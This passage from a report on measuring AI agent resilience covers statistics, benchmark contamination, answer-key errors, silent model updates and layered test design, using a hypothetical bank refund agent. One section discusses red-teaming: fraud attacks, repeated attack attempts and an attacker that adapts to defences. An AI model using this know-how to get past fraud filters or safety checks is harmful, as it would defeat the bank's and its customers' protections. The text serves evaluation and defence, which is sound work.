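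The three benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so a team testing resilience has to adapt the method. One way is to add the disturbance as another level of the statistical model, because 50 refunds interrupted by the same outage have more in common than 50 refunds interrupted by different outages.

Other guidance is less settled for agents. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented the university's research on agent reliability as relevant to the draft. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, does not cover tests of agents. It explains that these tests raise extra problems, such as agent reliability and the configuration of the test environment, but that many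 of its practices still apply.

### Comparing clean and disturbed runs

Resilience tests have a statistical advantage over ordinary benchmarks because they usually measure a change in performance. If testers run the same tasks with and without the disturbance, the difficulty of the tasks mostly cancels out.

Suppose a slow ledger lowers the refund agent's success rate from 1 to 0.9 on the easy tasks and from 0.6 to 0.4 on the hard ones. The average falls from 0.80 to 0.65, a drop of 0.15. The bank could use one set of 100 tasks for the clean runs and another for the disturbed runs, or the same 100 tasks for both. The standard errors of the drop are:

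| | One run of each task | Five runs of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Same tasks | 0.054 | 0.024 |

With five runs per task and the same tasks in the clean and disturbed conditions, the 95 percent interval for the drop is 0.10 to 0.20. With different tasks it is 0.07 to 0.23, and the bank would need about 268 tasks in each condition to get an interval as narrow as the first. Using the same tasks helps because tasks that are hard in clean runs tend to be hard in disturbed runs too. The covariance measures this tendency, and Miller's formula subtracts twice the covariance from the variance of the difference. With one run per task, random variation within tasks hides most of the benefit.

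Even when the tasks are paired, the clean and disturbed runs may take place under different conditions. If all the clean runs take place at night and all the disturbed runs during the day, a busier server may cause part of the drop. The bank should alternate the two kinds of run. It can also compare one group of clean runs with another, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls a null test. If the bank finds a clear drop between two clean groups, something other than the ledger is affecting the results.

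The fault-robustness score that Rabanser and colleagues use is the ratio of accuracy with faults to accuracy without them, capped at 1. The cap biases the score slightly downward. If the faults do no harm, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but every result above 1 is counted as exactly 1. A perfectly robust agent therefore averages slightly less than 1 over many tests. Publishing the uncapped ratio and its error avoids this bias.

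### When every attempt has to succeed

The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Like outcome consistency, it depends on whether an agent fails the same tasks each time.

If the refund agent has an 80 percent chance on every task, then for k = 5:

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 0.33

If it always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 60 percent chance on the rest:

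pass^5 = (1⁵ + 0.6⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.54

The averages are equal, but the second agent is more useful if the bank can work out which half of the cases it always gets right.

Bjarnason and colleagues report pass^5 next to pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. One of their agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent all five times. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure for a programmer who can run five attempts and keep the one that passes the tests. It is misleading for refunds, where a failed attempt may already have moved money. Pass^5 suits work that the agent repeats, such as handling the same kind of claim every day.

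Testers who have made more than k attempts at a task should use all of them to estimate pass^k. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. For eight successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252 = 0.22. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead would give 0.33, and that method overestimates pass^k on average. Pass^k falls as k rises for any agent that sometimes fails, so figures for k = 5 and k = 8 aren't comparable.

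### Small samples and rare failures

The usual formulas for error become unreliable with few tasks. If an agent succeeds on all 20 tasks in a test, the standard formula gives an error of zero, as if it were certain that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 84 to 100 percent for the success rate. Zhou and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues, who warn against using the standard method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

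A test can also have fewer independent tasks than prompts, as when the bank writes 100 requests and rewords each in five ways to get 500 prompts. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored this kind of grouping. In an outage test, the independent unit may be the outage rather than the request. Suppose the average success rate varies from one outage to another with a standard deviation of 0.06. With ten outages, the standard error can't fall below 0.06 ÷ √10 = 0.019, however many requests the bank sends during each outage.

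Errors like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

Estimating the rate of rare, severe failures takes much larger samples. Suppose the bank runs n independent trials and sees no double payment. If the true chance of a double payment in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05, which is about 3/n.

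After 100 trials without a double payment, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 double payments a month if the bank makes 10,000 refunds. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Running 100 tasks 30 times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because a flaw that affects only some kinds of request may not appear in those 100 tasks. If the grader catches only 80 percent of double payments, the upper bound on the rate after n trials with no detected failures rises from about 3 ÷ n to about 3 ÷ (0.8 × n).

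Fault injection can reduce the number of trials needed to study such failures. Suppose the payment tool crashes just after a payment in one refund in 1,000. If the bank causes 100 such crashes and sees no double payments, the rate of double payments after a crash is below about 3 percent. This cause would then produce at most about three double payments in 100,000 refunds. The bank would need about 100,000 ordinary trials to show the same thing without fault injection. The calculation covers only this cause and depends on the estimate of how often real crashes happen.

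### Should outputs be deterministic?

Deterministic outputs are very useful for debugging. If the agent pays someone twice in trial 37, engineers can replay the trial exactly, change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. When outputs vary between runs, they can't easily tell a successful fix from a lucky run.

Deterministic settings can do harm when the bank wants to estimate how well its agent will serve customers. If the bank makes its agent deterministic, a task that had a 60 percent chance of success will either always succeed or always fail. The bank gets the same score each time, which looks precise, but the standard error for 100 tasks is still 0.040, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it. Unless the live system is deterministic too, customers will still experience variation that doesn't show up in the test. Even if it is, customers word their requests differently,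 and a small change in wording can lead the agent to take different steps.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce error for much the same reason. His example uses true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 makes the model always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the between-task variance from 1/12 at the normal temperature to 1/4. Uncertainty that repeated runs could have reduced has become between-task variance, which they can't reduce.

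A bank that runs its own model can make each trial repeatable and still measure the normal variation between trials. It can keep the normal temperature, give each trial a different seed for the random draws, and record the seeds. With batch-invariant kernels, the same hardware and recorded tool replies, engineers can then replay any trial exactly. The main drawback is lower speed. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that switching off batching severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle, and that batch-invariant kernels add a fixed overhead even when a request doesn't need a repeatable answer. The bank could use the slower mode only for tests and investigations, after checking that its average scores match those of the live system.

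A bank that rents its model usually can't do this. It can still replay recorded replies to find a fault in the surrounding software, but if it changes the agent's instructions, it has to run the test repeatedly to find out whether the fix worked.

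## What happens to the results when the test data, the model or the attacker changes?

Suppose the bank tests its agent every three months, and the share of disturbed cases it handles correctly rises from 0.80 to 0.86 over a year. The agent may have become more resilient, but the score could also have risen because test cases leaked into the model's training data, someone corrected the answers used for grading, the mock ledger or the refund policy changed, or the provider updated the model without changing its name. Running the test more often won't distinguish these causes, since each one shifts the average itself.

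### Leaked test items

Contamination means that a model has trained on test items or their answers. It tends to make a trend in scores look better than it is, because newer models train on newer copies of the web, which contain more discussion of the test.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known recent example of a benchmark that became unreliable because models had seen some of its tasks in training. The tasks come from public code repositories that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden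 tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Its evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of recall using the same questioning.

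In a resilience test, contamination can also make faults look less harmful than they are. Suppose the refund agent gets 90 percent of unfamiliar cases right in normal conditions and 60 percent when the ledger is faulty, a ratio of 0.67. Now suppose its model has memorised the correct decisions for 30 percent of the cases and gets these right whether or not the ledger works. Its normal score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93 and its score with faults rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72. The ratio rises to 0.77, even though the agent handles a faulty ledger no better than before.

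The bank can look for leaks by writing new cases and comparing scores. If the agent gets 0.90 on last year's cases and 0.80 on the new ones, either the old cases leaked or the new ones are harder. If an older model that finished training before either set existed scores about the same on both, a leak is the more likely explanation.

### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key usually lower scores, and they lower the best systems' scores most. Suppose each refund case has two possible decisions, pay or refuse, and the key is wrong for 10 percent of the cases. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, since some of its mistakes match mistakes in the key. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.86. The measured gap between them is therefore 12 points instead of 15. When somebody corrects the key, both scores rise although neither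 agent has changed.

As AI systems become better than the people who write the answer keys, errors in those keys become easier to find. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems where the experts' solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Astra's answers to these problems all matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two problems left a convention unspecified, so they changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

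These errors were found because a strong agent disagreed with the key. When the agent gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody has a reason to recheck it. The same bias affects a larger audit, Ansari, Sun and colleagues' *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which physicists checked six benchmarks. On four of them, they examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This saved expert time but favoured that model. On one of the four, PHYBench, the audit moved it from last of three models to first, though by less than a point. Some of the original marking was plainly wrong. For example, an automatic grader had given no credit for P/(3√6) because the key contained the equivalent (√6/18)P.

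Correcting an answer key can also involve dropping questions. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about condensed matter, the physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Since they dropped only one problem, nearly all of that rise must come from the repairs. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82 percent, so much of this rise may come from the smaller set.

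SWE-bench Verified had faulty grading as well as leaks. Engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. The most common flaw was tests that required details of the original fix and rejected other fixes that worked. The engineers chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems alone mean that at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously flawed.

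The bank should therefore check a random sample of its cases, including some that its agent apparently got right. It should also store every agent's outputs, so that it can regrade them all whenever the answer key changes. If an old agent's outputs are gone, it can't be regraded, and its score can't be compared directly with scores based on the new key.

### Changes in the environment

When a bank extends its refund window from 30 to 60 days, refusing a 45-day-old claim as too late becomes wrong. If the test still uses the old rule, an agent that has adapted to the change will fail these cases, while one that hasn't will pass. Measured evolvability then falls even though the agent's real ability has risen.

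This kind of problem builds up quickly in tests on live websites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, became outdated within two years. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 tasks on live sites. Thirteen had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition, and 16 depended on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach, so scores on those 29 tasks are poor evidence of an agent's ability.

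Repairing such a test can make results hard to compare. WebVoyager, another web benchmark, began with 643 tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026) used 588 of them and *Back to Basics* (2026) used 536, and both moved old travel dates into the future. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one team dropped 55 tasks as impossible although many were only difficult, and another made tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five. If an agent completes 80 percent of the 643 tasks but none of the 55 that were dropped, its score rises to 87 percent when those tasks are removed.

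Testers can catch many changes by replaying a recorded run. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeats the recorded clicks on the live site without calling a language model. It keeps the task if at least three replays reach the right page. If fewer do, a model receives the exact target and checks whether the task is still possible. The bank could replay a few known refunds each morning to check that the mock ledger still behaves the same way.

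A replay can show that the environment has changed, but testers need to run the same tasks in both versions to measure how much the change affects the agent. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) used three websites with six interfaces each, modelled on different eras of the web, and kept the 231 task goals and the underlying data constant. Agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents working from text became brittle after training on a single version. The bank could run the same refunds on the old and new releases of its ledger software and attribute any drop in performance beyond ordinary variation to the new release.

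### A new model behind the same name

A bank that rents its model may unknowingly test a different system. Providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version they currently recommend, and dated names that customers expect to stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published which version each general name pointed to. None let outsiders verify that the model they served was the one described in its safety evaluations.

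In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up. Each round made 5,400 calls with the same set of prompts, which differed from one another only in the founder's name and university. Taken together, nine measured effects of gender, origin and university changed between rounds by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage of attending an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of a French name over a White American one fell from 0.30 to zero.

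None of the nine changes was statistically clear on its own under the study's strictest test. The 2025 run didn't record which version the provider reported serving, so the only evidence of which model was tested is the code that made the requests. The third round, five weeks after the second, is the most useful part for testers, because without it they couldn't judge whether the earlier move in the elite advantage from 0.47 to 0.37 was unusual. In the third round the advantage was 0.38, almost the same as in the second.

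Facchini studied bias, but the same risk applies to resilience trends. If the provider's update makes the agent better at noticing stale data, the bank's engineers may credit their own repair for the improvement. If the update makes the agent worse, they may undo a repair that worked. They can't predict which way an update will skew the results, whereas they can with a leak.

Continuous monitoring is cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so they looked for large jumps between the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models,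 which one might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the monitoring took place in 2025, so it doesn't rule out the later change that Facchini reports.

At GPT-4.1's prices, the method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for an hourly test of 100 algebra questions. But only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm justifies rerunning the full test but doesn't show whether resilience has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and the host's records confirm that one of the eight had switched to an entirely different model under the same name.

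The bank can measure an update's effect on the agent by counting the decisions that change. *RADE* (2026) proposes the statistic D, the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to staff. Suppose 40 of 500 refund decisions change, so D is 0.08. If 20 of the changes correct a mistake and 20 introduce one, accuracy stays the same and doesn't show that the agent changed. But if two runs of the same version already differ on 25 requests, much of the 0.08 is ordinary variation. D also doesn't detect when an agent makes the same decision but explains it falsely, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

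The judge model can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator in one experiment. Eight runs in May 2026 found a strong effect, and eight in June found an effect of exactly zero. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that the provider must have updated the model. That is plausible but unconfirmed, and exact zeros in all eight runs could also be due to a software fault. Either way, a tester who saw only the agent's scores might have blamed the agent. The bank can guard against this by keeping 200 old outputs with human grades and having the judge regrade them before each test.

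### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers all four kinds of change, and most of them cause new problems.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the environment | Changes in websites, software and policies | The copy becomes less like the real system |
| Dated versions of the test and key | Knowing which scores are comparable | Staff must maintain and store old versions |
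| Private items | Leaks | Outsiders can't inspect or rerun the test |
| Regularly refreshed items | Leaks and outdated tasks | New items are expensive and may differ in difficulty |
| Shared core of anchor items | Linking one version to the next | Repeated use makes the core likelier to leak |

Frozen copies are often unrealistic from the start. Yuan and colleagues' *WebForge* criticises existing frozen websites for lacking pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, and adds such nuisances to its own. A bank can freeze a model only if it holds the weights. Otherwise the provider can change or retire the model, and Facchini found that providers give between zero and six months' notice. Three of the four models in the 2025 round were no longer available in the same way a year later. The bank should therefore run the old and new models side by side before the old one disappears, even though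 this doubles the cost of that round.

Dated versions take little work by comparison. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at intervals, recording every change as a new version and archiving the old ones. Archiving keeps an old score interpretable, but it can't restore a website that has since changed. RMSWeb avoids part of this problem by running all the models it compares in the same period, so that the websites are the same for each. To do the same, the bank would have to pay to run its older agents on every new test.

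Keeping test items private protects a test only until they leak, and sending them to a model hosted by another company reveals them to that company. Public tests can include canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter the files out of training data, but this works only if developers cooperate. OpenAI calls private tasks written and graded by experts "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

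### Comparing two versions of a test

Suppose the bank replaces its test cases, and its agent's score falls from 0.80 on the old version to 0.72 on the new one. A reference system that nobody has changed falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The reference system can't have become worse, so the new version is probably harder. Subtraction gives a first estimate:

drop that the harder test explains = 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06

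drop that remains = (0.80 − 0.72) − 0.06 = 0.02

Most of the apparent decline therefore comes from the harder test. But a harder test doesn't lower every score by the same amount. A system that scores 0.04 on the old version can't fall by 0.06, and one that scores 0.98 probably does well on the harder cases too. A common way to allow for this is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.

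The reference system's log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.58, so the new version is harder by 0.27. The agent started at 1.39. If the agent hadn't changed, it would now be at 1.39 − 0.27 = 1.12, which is a score of 0.75. It actually scored 0.72, so the remaining drop is 0.03, compared with 0.02 when subtracting scores directly. The two methods nearly agree here, but for a system that started at 0.98, subtraction gives an expected new score of 0.92 and log-odds give 0.97.

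Neither figure shows that the agent has declined. If each of the four scores comes from 500 separate tasks, the standard error of the remaining drop is about 0.04, and the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.10 to a gain of 0.06. The bank can narrow this interval by giving both systems the same tasks. It should also use several reference systems, because one of them might be unusually bad at something that appears more often in the new version. At least one should be an open-weight model that the bank runs itself, with the same software and settings each time, because a rented model may change without notice.

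Anchor items, which are cases that appear in both versions of the test, provide a second way to link the two versions' scores. If 100 of the 500 cases are anchors, and the agent scores 0.80 on them both times but 0.70 on the 400 new cases, the new cases are probably harder than the anchors. If its score on the anchors falls, the agent has probably changed. A leak of the anchors can mislead the bank, because an agent that has memorised them will appear stable or even improved while it gets worse at everything else.

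### Item response theory

The log-odds calculation treats all the tasks in a test as equally hard. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, doesn't. Like NIST's mixed models, it estimates difficulty and ability together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, uses this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73 percent if a is 1 and 88 percent if a is 2.

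Testers start with a table of which systems succeeded on which items. Software then estimates the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. An item that only strong systems pass gets a high difficulty, and a system that passes difficult items gets a high ability. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the chances of success unchanged. Testers therefore keep the difficulties of the anchor items fixed. This puts new items and new systems on the same scale as the old ones, so testers can compare agents that took different versions of the test.

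The method relies on several assumptions. The model must include enough abilities to explain the results. It often includes only one, but the refund agent may be good at handling outages and bad at handling fraud. The chance of success must rise with ability along the assumed curve. For a system of a given ability, success on one item must not affect the chance of success on another. This assumption fails if 50 refunds share the same ledger outage. Each item must be equally difficult for every system, and its difficulty must not change over time. A system's ability must also stay constant during the test.

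Contamination breaks the assumption that an item is equally difficult for every system, because a leaked item becomes easier only for the systems that saw it. This also makes leaks easier to spot. A system of middling ability that passes very hard items but fails easier ones should be checked for leaks, as should GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks. But reliable difficulty estimates need results from many systems, so a bank with two agents would have to use estimates from an industry-wide test.

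### Attack sets that defenders have seen

The same equation can describe attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab treats an attack's strength as its difficulty and a system's ability to resist as θ. An attack that all current systems resist no longer helps to compare them.

A fixed set of attacks makes a system look easier to defend than it is once its developers have seen them. Developers train on the attacks, add filters for them and choose settings that stop them. This is sensible because known weaknesses are dangerous, but it makes the attacks much weaker against that system than against others. Suppose the bank's agent blocks 98 percent of last year's fraud cases but only 80 percent of newly written ones of the same general kind. The 80 percent better indicates how the agent would do against a new fraudster, though the 98 percent is still useful for checking that old weaknesses remain closed. Even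 80 percent may be too high, since a real fraudster can change tactics after each refusal.

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "safety wind tunnel" to keep the test current. An attacker generates challenges for the system, and a verifier judges whether the responses break safety limits. The attacker learns from incidents in real use and becomes stronger as the system improves. The wind tunnel also rechecks old weaknesses after each change. This is a position paper, so it gives a reason to expect better coverage of new attacks but does not measure the benefit.

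If the attacker keeps pace with the defence, the score may hardly move. Suppose the bank's agent resists 90 percent of attacks in January and 90 percent in June. The two results alone are consistent with no progress or with a great deal. If the bank has kept copies of both agents and both attackers, it can test every pairing:

| | January's attacker | June's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| January's agent | 0.90 | 0.74 |
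| June's agent | 0.97 | 0.90 |

June's agent does better against both attackers, so it has probably improved, but the size of the improvement is harder to estimate. The January column may exaggerate it, because June's agent has trained on January's attacks. The June column may understate it, because June's attacker developed its attacks against recent agents and may be less effective against an old one. The bank should publish the current score of 0.90 to describe today's risk, and the other three figures to show the trend.

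The number of attempts an attacker makes affects the results as much as the attacker's version does. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working and the attacker makes 392 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98 percent. Real attacks vary in their chance of working, and many almost never work, so the average success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than in this formula. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that some studies count a single attempt and others count the best of many, so their success rates can't be compared.

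The bank should therefore report the share of fraud goals achieved after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It should also report the time and money spent, what the attacker knew about the defences, whether the attacker could respond to refusals, the version of any AI model it used, and what counted as success. $1,000 may buy more and better attempts next year, so a fixed dollar budget isn't a fixed level of effort. The judge also needs rechecking, because if it wrongly flags one agent's cautious replies more often than another's, the two success rates will differ even if the agents are equally secure.

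### Systems that learn during the test

An agent with lasting memory may change during a test. If it learns from an outage in the tenth case, it has more experience when the next outage occurs, so its average score depends on the order of the cases.

To measure an agent's resilience at one moment, testers can save its state and restore it before each case, or run each case on a separate copy. The state includes the agent's memory, document index, queue of unfinished refunds and, if training continues, the model's weights. Testers also have to restore the mock ledger. If they reset only the memory, the agent will find payments that aren't in its memory, which adds an unplanned disturbance to the test.

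Resetting also erases the learning, so measuring evolvability requires copies that keep their memories through several disturbances. Testers need these alongside the fresh copies that the second-exposure measure requires. Suppose the bank gives each of 20 copies the same 30 disturbances in a different random order. If the copies do better on later disturbances, learning is the likely reason, since the later ones are no easier on average. The 600 results come from only 20 independent histories, so the bank should base its error estimate on how much the copies differ.

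If a provider's service learns from its customers, the bank may be unable to do any of this. A new account with an empty memory may still use a model that has trained on the bank's earlier tests.

Sun and colleagues' wind tunnel would store the attacks, the system's responses and the verifier's verdicts, and use them for further safety training. This may well make the system safer, but it also turns test items into training data. Anyone who wanted an independent score would have to keep a separate set of attacks out of training and replace it once engineers had used the results to make repairs. The proposal also includes a "reset-and-recover" mechanism, which halts a system that goes beyond its safety limits and builds a new verified checkpoint from trusted parts and updated knowledge of threats. Unlike a saved copy restored for a test, the rebuilt checkpoint is a new system, so it needs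 its own test results.

The live agent keeps learning after the bank copies it, so a test of the copy saved on 1 March describes the agent only as it was that day. The bank could save and test a new copy each month, and measure D between each new copy and the previous one to see how far the agent's decisions have moved. If they move too far within a month, the bank can test more often. It can also switch off learning between tests, but then the agent will be slower to adapt to a new kind of fraud.

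## Can one evaluation be realistic, broad and repeatable at the same time?

No single test can be fully realistic, broad and repeatable at once, and a larger budget would solve only part of the problem. Government testers from several countries faced this problem in 2025, when they tested AI agents for fraud and data leaks. Some of the public benchmarks they started from used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, which made the tools flexible but their replies unpredictable. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers wrote the tools by hand instead, so that agents would face consistent tools in every language. This made the test more repeatable but less realistic, because their imitation of the search tool on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept some common search commands that work on the real site and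 that agents often used.

### Where the demands conflict

Realism conflicts with repeatability because live conditions happen only once. The bank can cut its ledger connection for five minutes on two consecutive Tuesdays, but it will have different customers, different staff and a different queue each time. If it replays a recording of the first Tuesday, the conditions stay the same, but the customers can no longer react to the agent.

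With a fixed budget, testing more disturbances makes the estimate for each one less precise. Suppose the bank can afford 1,500 simulated trials and its agent succeeds in 80 percent of them. If all the trials use one disturbance, the standard error of the success rate is 0.010. If the bank spreads them evenly over the risk team's 40 disturbances, each gets about 37 trials and has a standard error of about 0.065, so the 95 percent interval for each runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.93. Testing the 780 possible pairs of disturbances would leave about two trials per pair.

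A third conflict is over whether to publish the test. Other teams can reproduce a published test, but developers can also train on it, knowingly or not. Keeping the test secret avoids this problem, but then outsiders can't check whether its answer key is right or whether its disturbances resemble anything that happens at a bank.

More money eases the conflict over coverage, and a trusted intermediary can ease the conflict over secrecy. But no one can exactly recreate the real conditions of a particular day, so the bank needs separate tests for realism and repeatability, and a way to link their results.

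### A layered design

One solution is to run many cheap replays, fewer simulations and a rare live exercise. With invented prices, the bank's budget might look like this:

| Layer | Trials | Price of each | Total | Standard error at a success rate of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of recorded cases | 20,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 | 0.003 |
| Simulations | 1,500 | $20 | $30,000 | 0.010 |
| Live exercise | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No rate possible |

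The total is $60,000. The standard errors assume that the trials are independent. The live exercise can't be used to estimate a rate, even if it affects 300 refunds, because all 300 share the same outage, staff and hour.

The live exercise costs $20,000, a third of the budget, and yields one observation. If the bank spent that money on another 1,000 simulations instead, the standard error of the simulation layer would fall only from 0.010 to 0.008. The extra simulations would also share any mistake in the simulator, which a live exercise might reveal.

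The bank can compare results across the layers only if they share some scenarios. Suppose ten of the 40 disturbances appear in both the replays and the simulations, and one of those ten, a five-minute ledger outage, also appears in the live exercise. Each shared scenario gets 100 simulated trials. The other 500 trials are split among the remaining 30 disturbances, at about 17 each. That is too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate but enough to notice a serious weakness. If the agent fails one time in ten, 17 independent trials have an 83 percent chance of including at least one failure.

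The bank can check the replays against the simulations. Suppose the agent correctly handles 90 percent of 400 replayed cases of the ledger outage but only 78 percent of the 100 simulated ones. The standard error of this 12-point gap is 4.4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because simulated customers resend their requests, which recorded customers can't do. The bank should then keep the replays for checking software changes and stop using them to estimate how well its agent handles outages.

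The bank uses the live exercise to check the simulator. Before the exercise starts, the bank writes down what the simulator predicts, such as how soon the agent will notice the outage and whether it will pay anyone twice. If the simulator showed no double payments in 100 outages and the exercise produces two, the simulator is probably wrong. An exercise with no double payments is much weaker evidence that the simulator is right, because an agent that pays someone twice in 30 percent of real outages would have a 70 percent chance of not doing so in a single exercise.

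When choosing which cases to move up a layer, the bank should simulate the replays that the agent failed and a random sample of those it passed. Simulating only the failed replays would find false alarms but miss false passes, which are more dangerous.

Even together, the layers don't cover a disturbance that nobody listed, or an hour-long outage that affects every customer, which the bank can check only against records of past incidents.

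*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests combining automated tests with other methods in a layered approach, and starting with small runs before paying for a full one. This official guidance does not support any particular split of the budget, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

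### What another team needs

A second laboratory can't reproduce the bank's results from a score and a description of the method. It needs at least this:

| Item | What the bank should hand over |
|---|---|
| Model version | Dated name, provider and dates of the test |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, limits on time and tokens |
| Prompts | The agent's full instructions, including any warning that tools may fail |
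| Tools | Code, versions and permissions |
| Safeguards | The fraud filter, the payment cap and whether each was on |
| Environment image | A saved copy of the mock ledger, the policy documents and the agent's starting memory |
| Disturbance schedule | What failed, at which step, for how long, and the random seeds |
| Judge | The judge model, its instructions and its error rates against human graders |
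| Raw logs | Every message, tool call and grade |
| Exclusions | Every trial left out, with the reason |

The cybersecurity half of the joint exercise shows why these details matter. Two models attempted 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. One model's success rate fell at high temperatures, while the other's barely changed. The testers suspect the difference comes from two other settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which were much stricter for the steadier model. Anyone who had recorded only the temperature would have missed this explanation.

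In another variation, the testers took away the agents' tool for running Python code but left it in the instructions. The agents sometimes tried to call the missing tool, then generally found another way to run Python. Success rates fell only a little. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens as before and the other 120 times as many, so the record should also include how many tokens each trial used.

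The logs contained evidence of mistakes in the test itself. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 percent of one model's failed cases and 13 percent of the other's. The agents could still have solved some of those tasks another way, so the faults don't fully excuse the failures. Someone who saw only the final scores would have blamed the agents for all of them.

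The bank can't publish everything in the table, because its logs may contain customers' personal data and its disturbance schedule may include attacks that work. It could publish an edited version and give the full record to a laboratory under contract.

### What testers actually share

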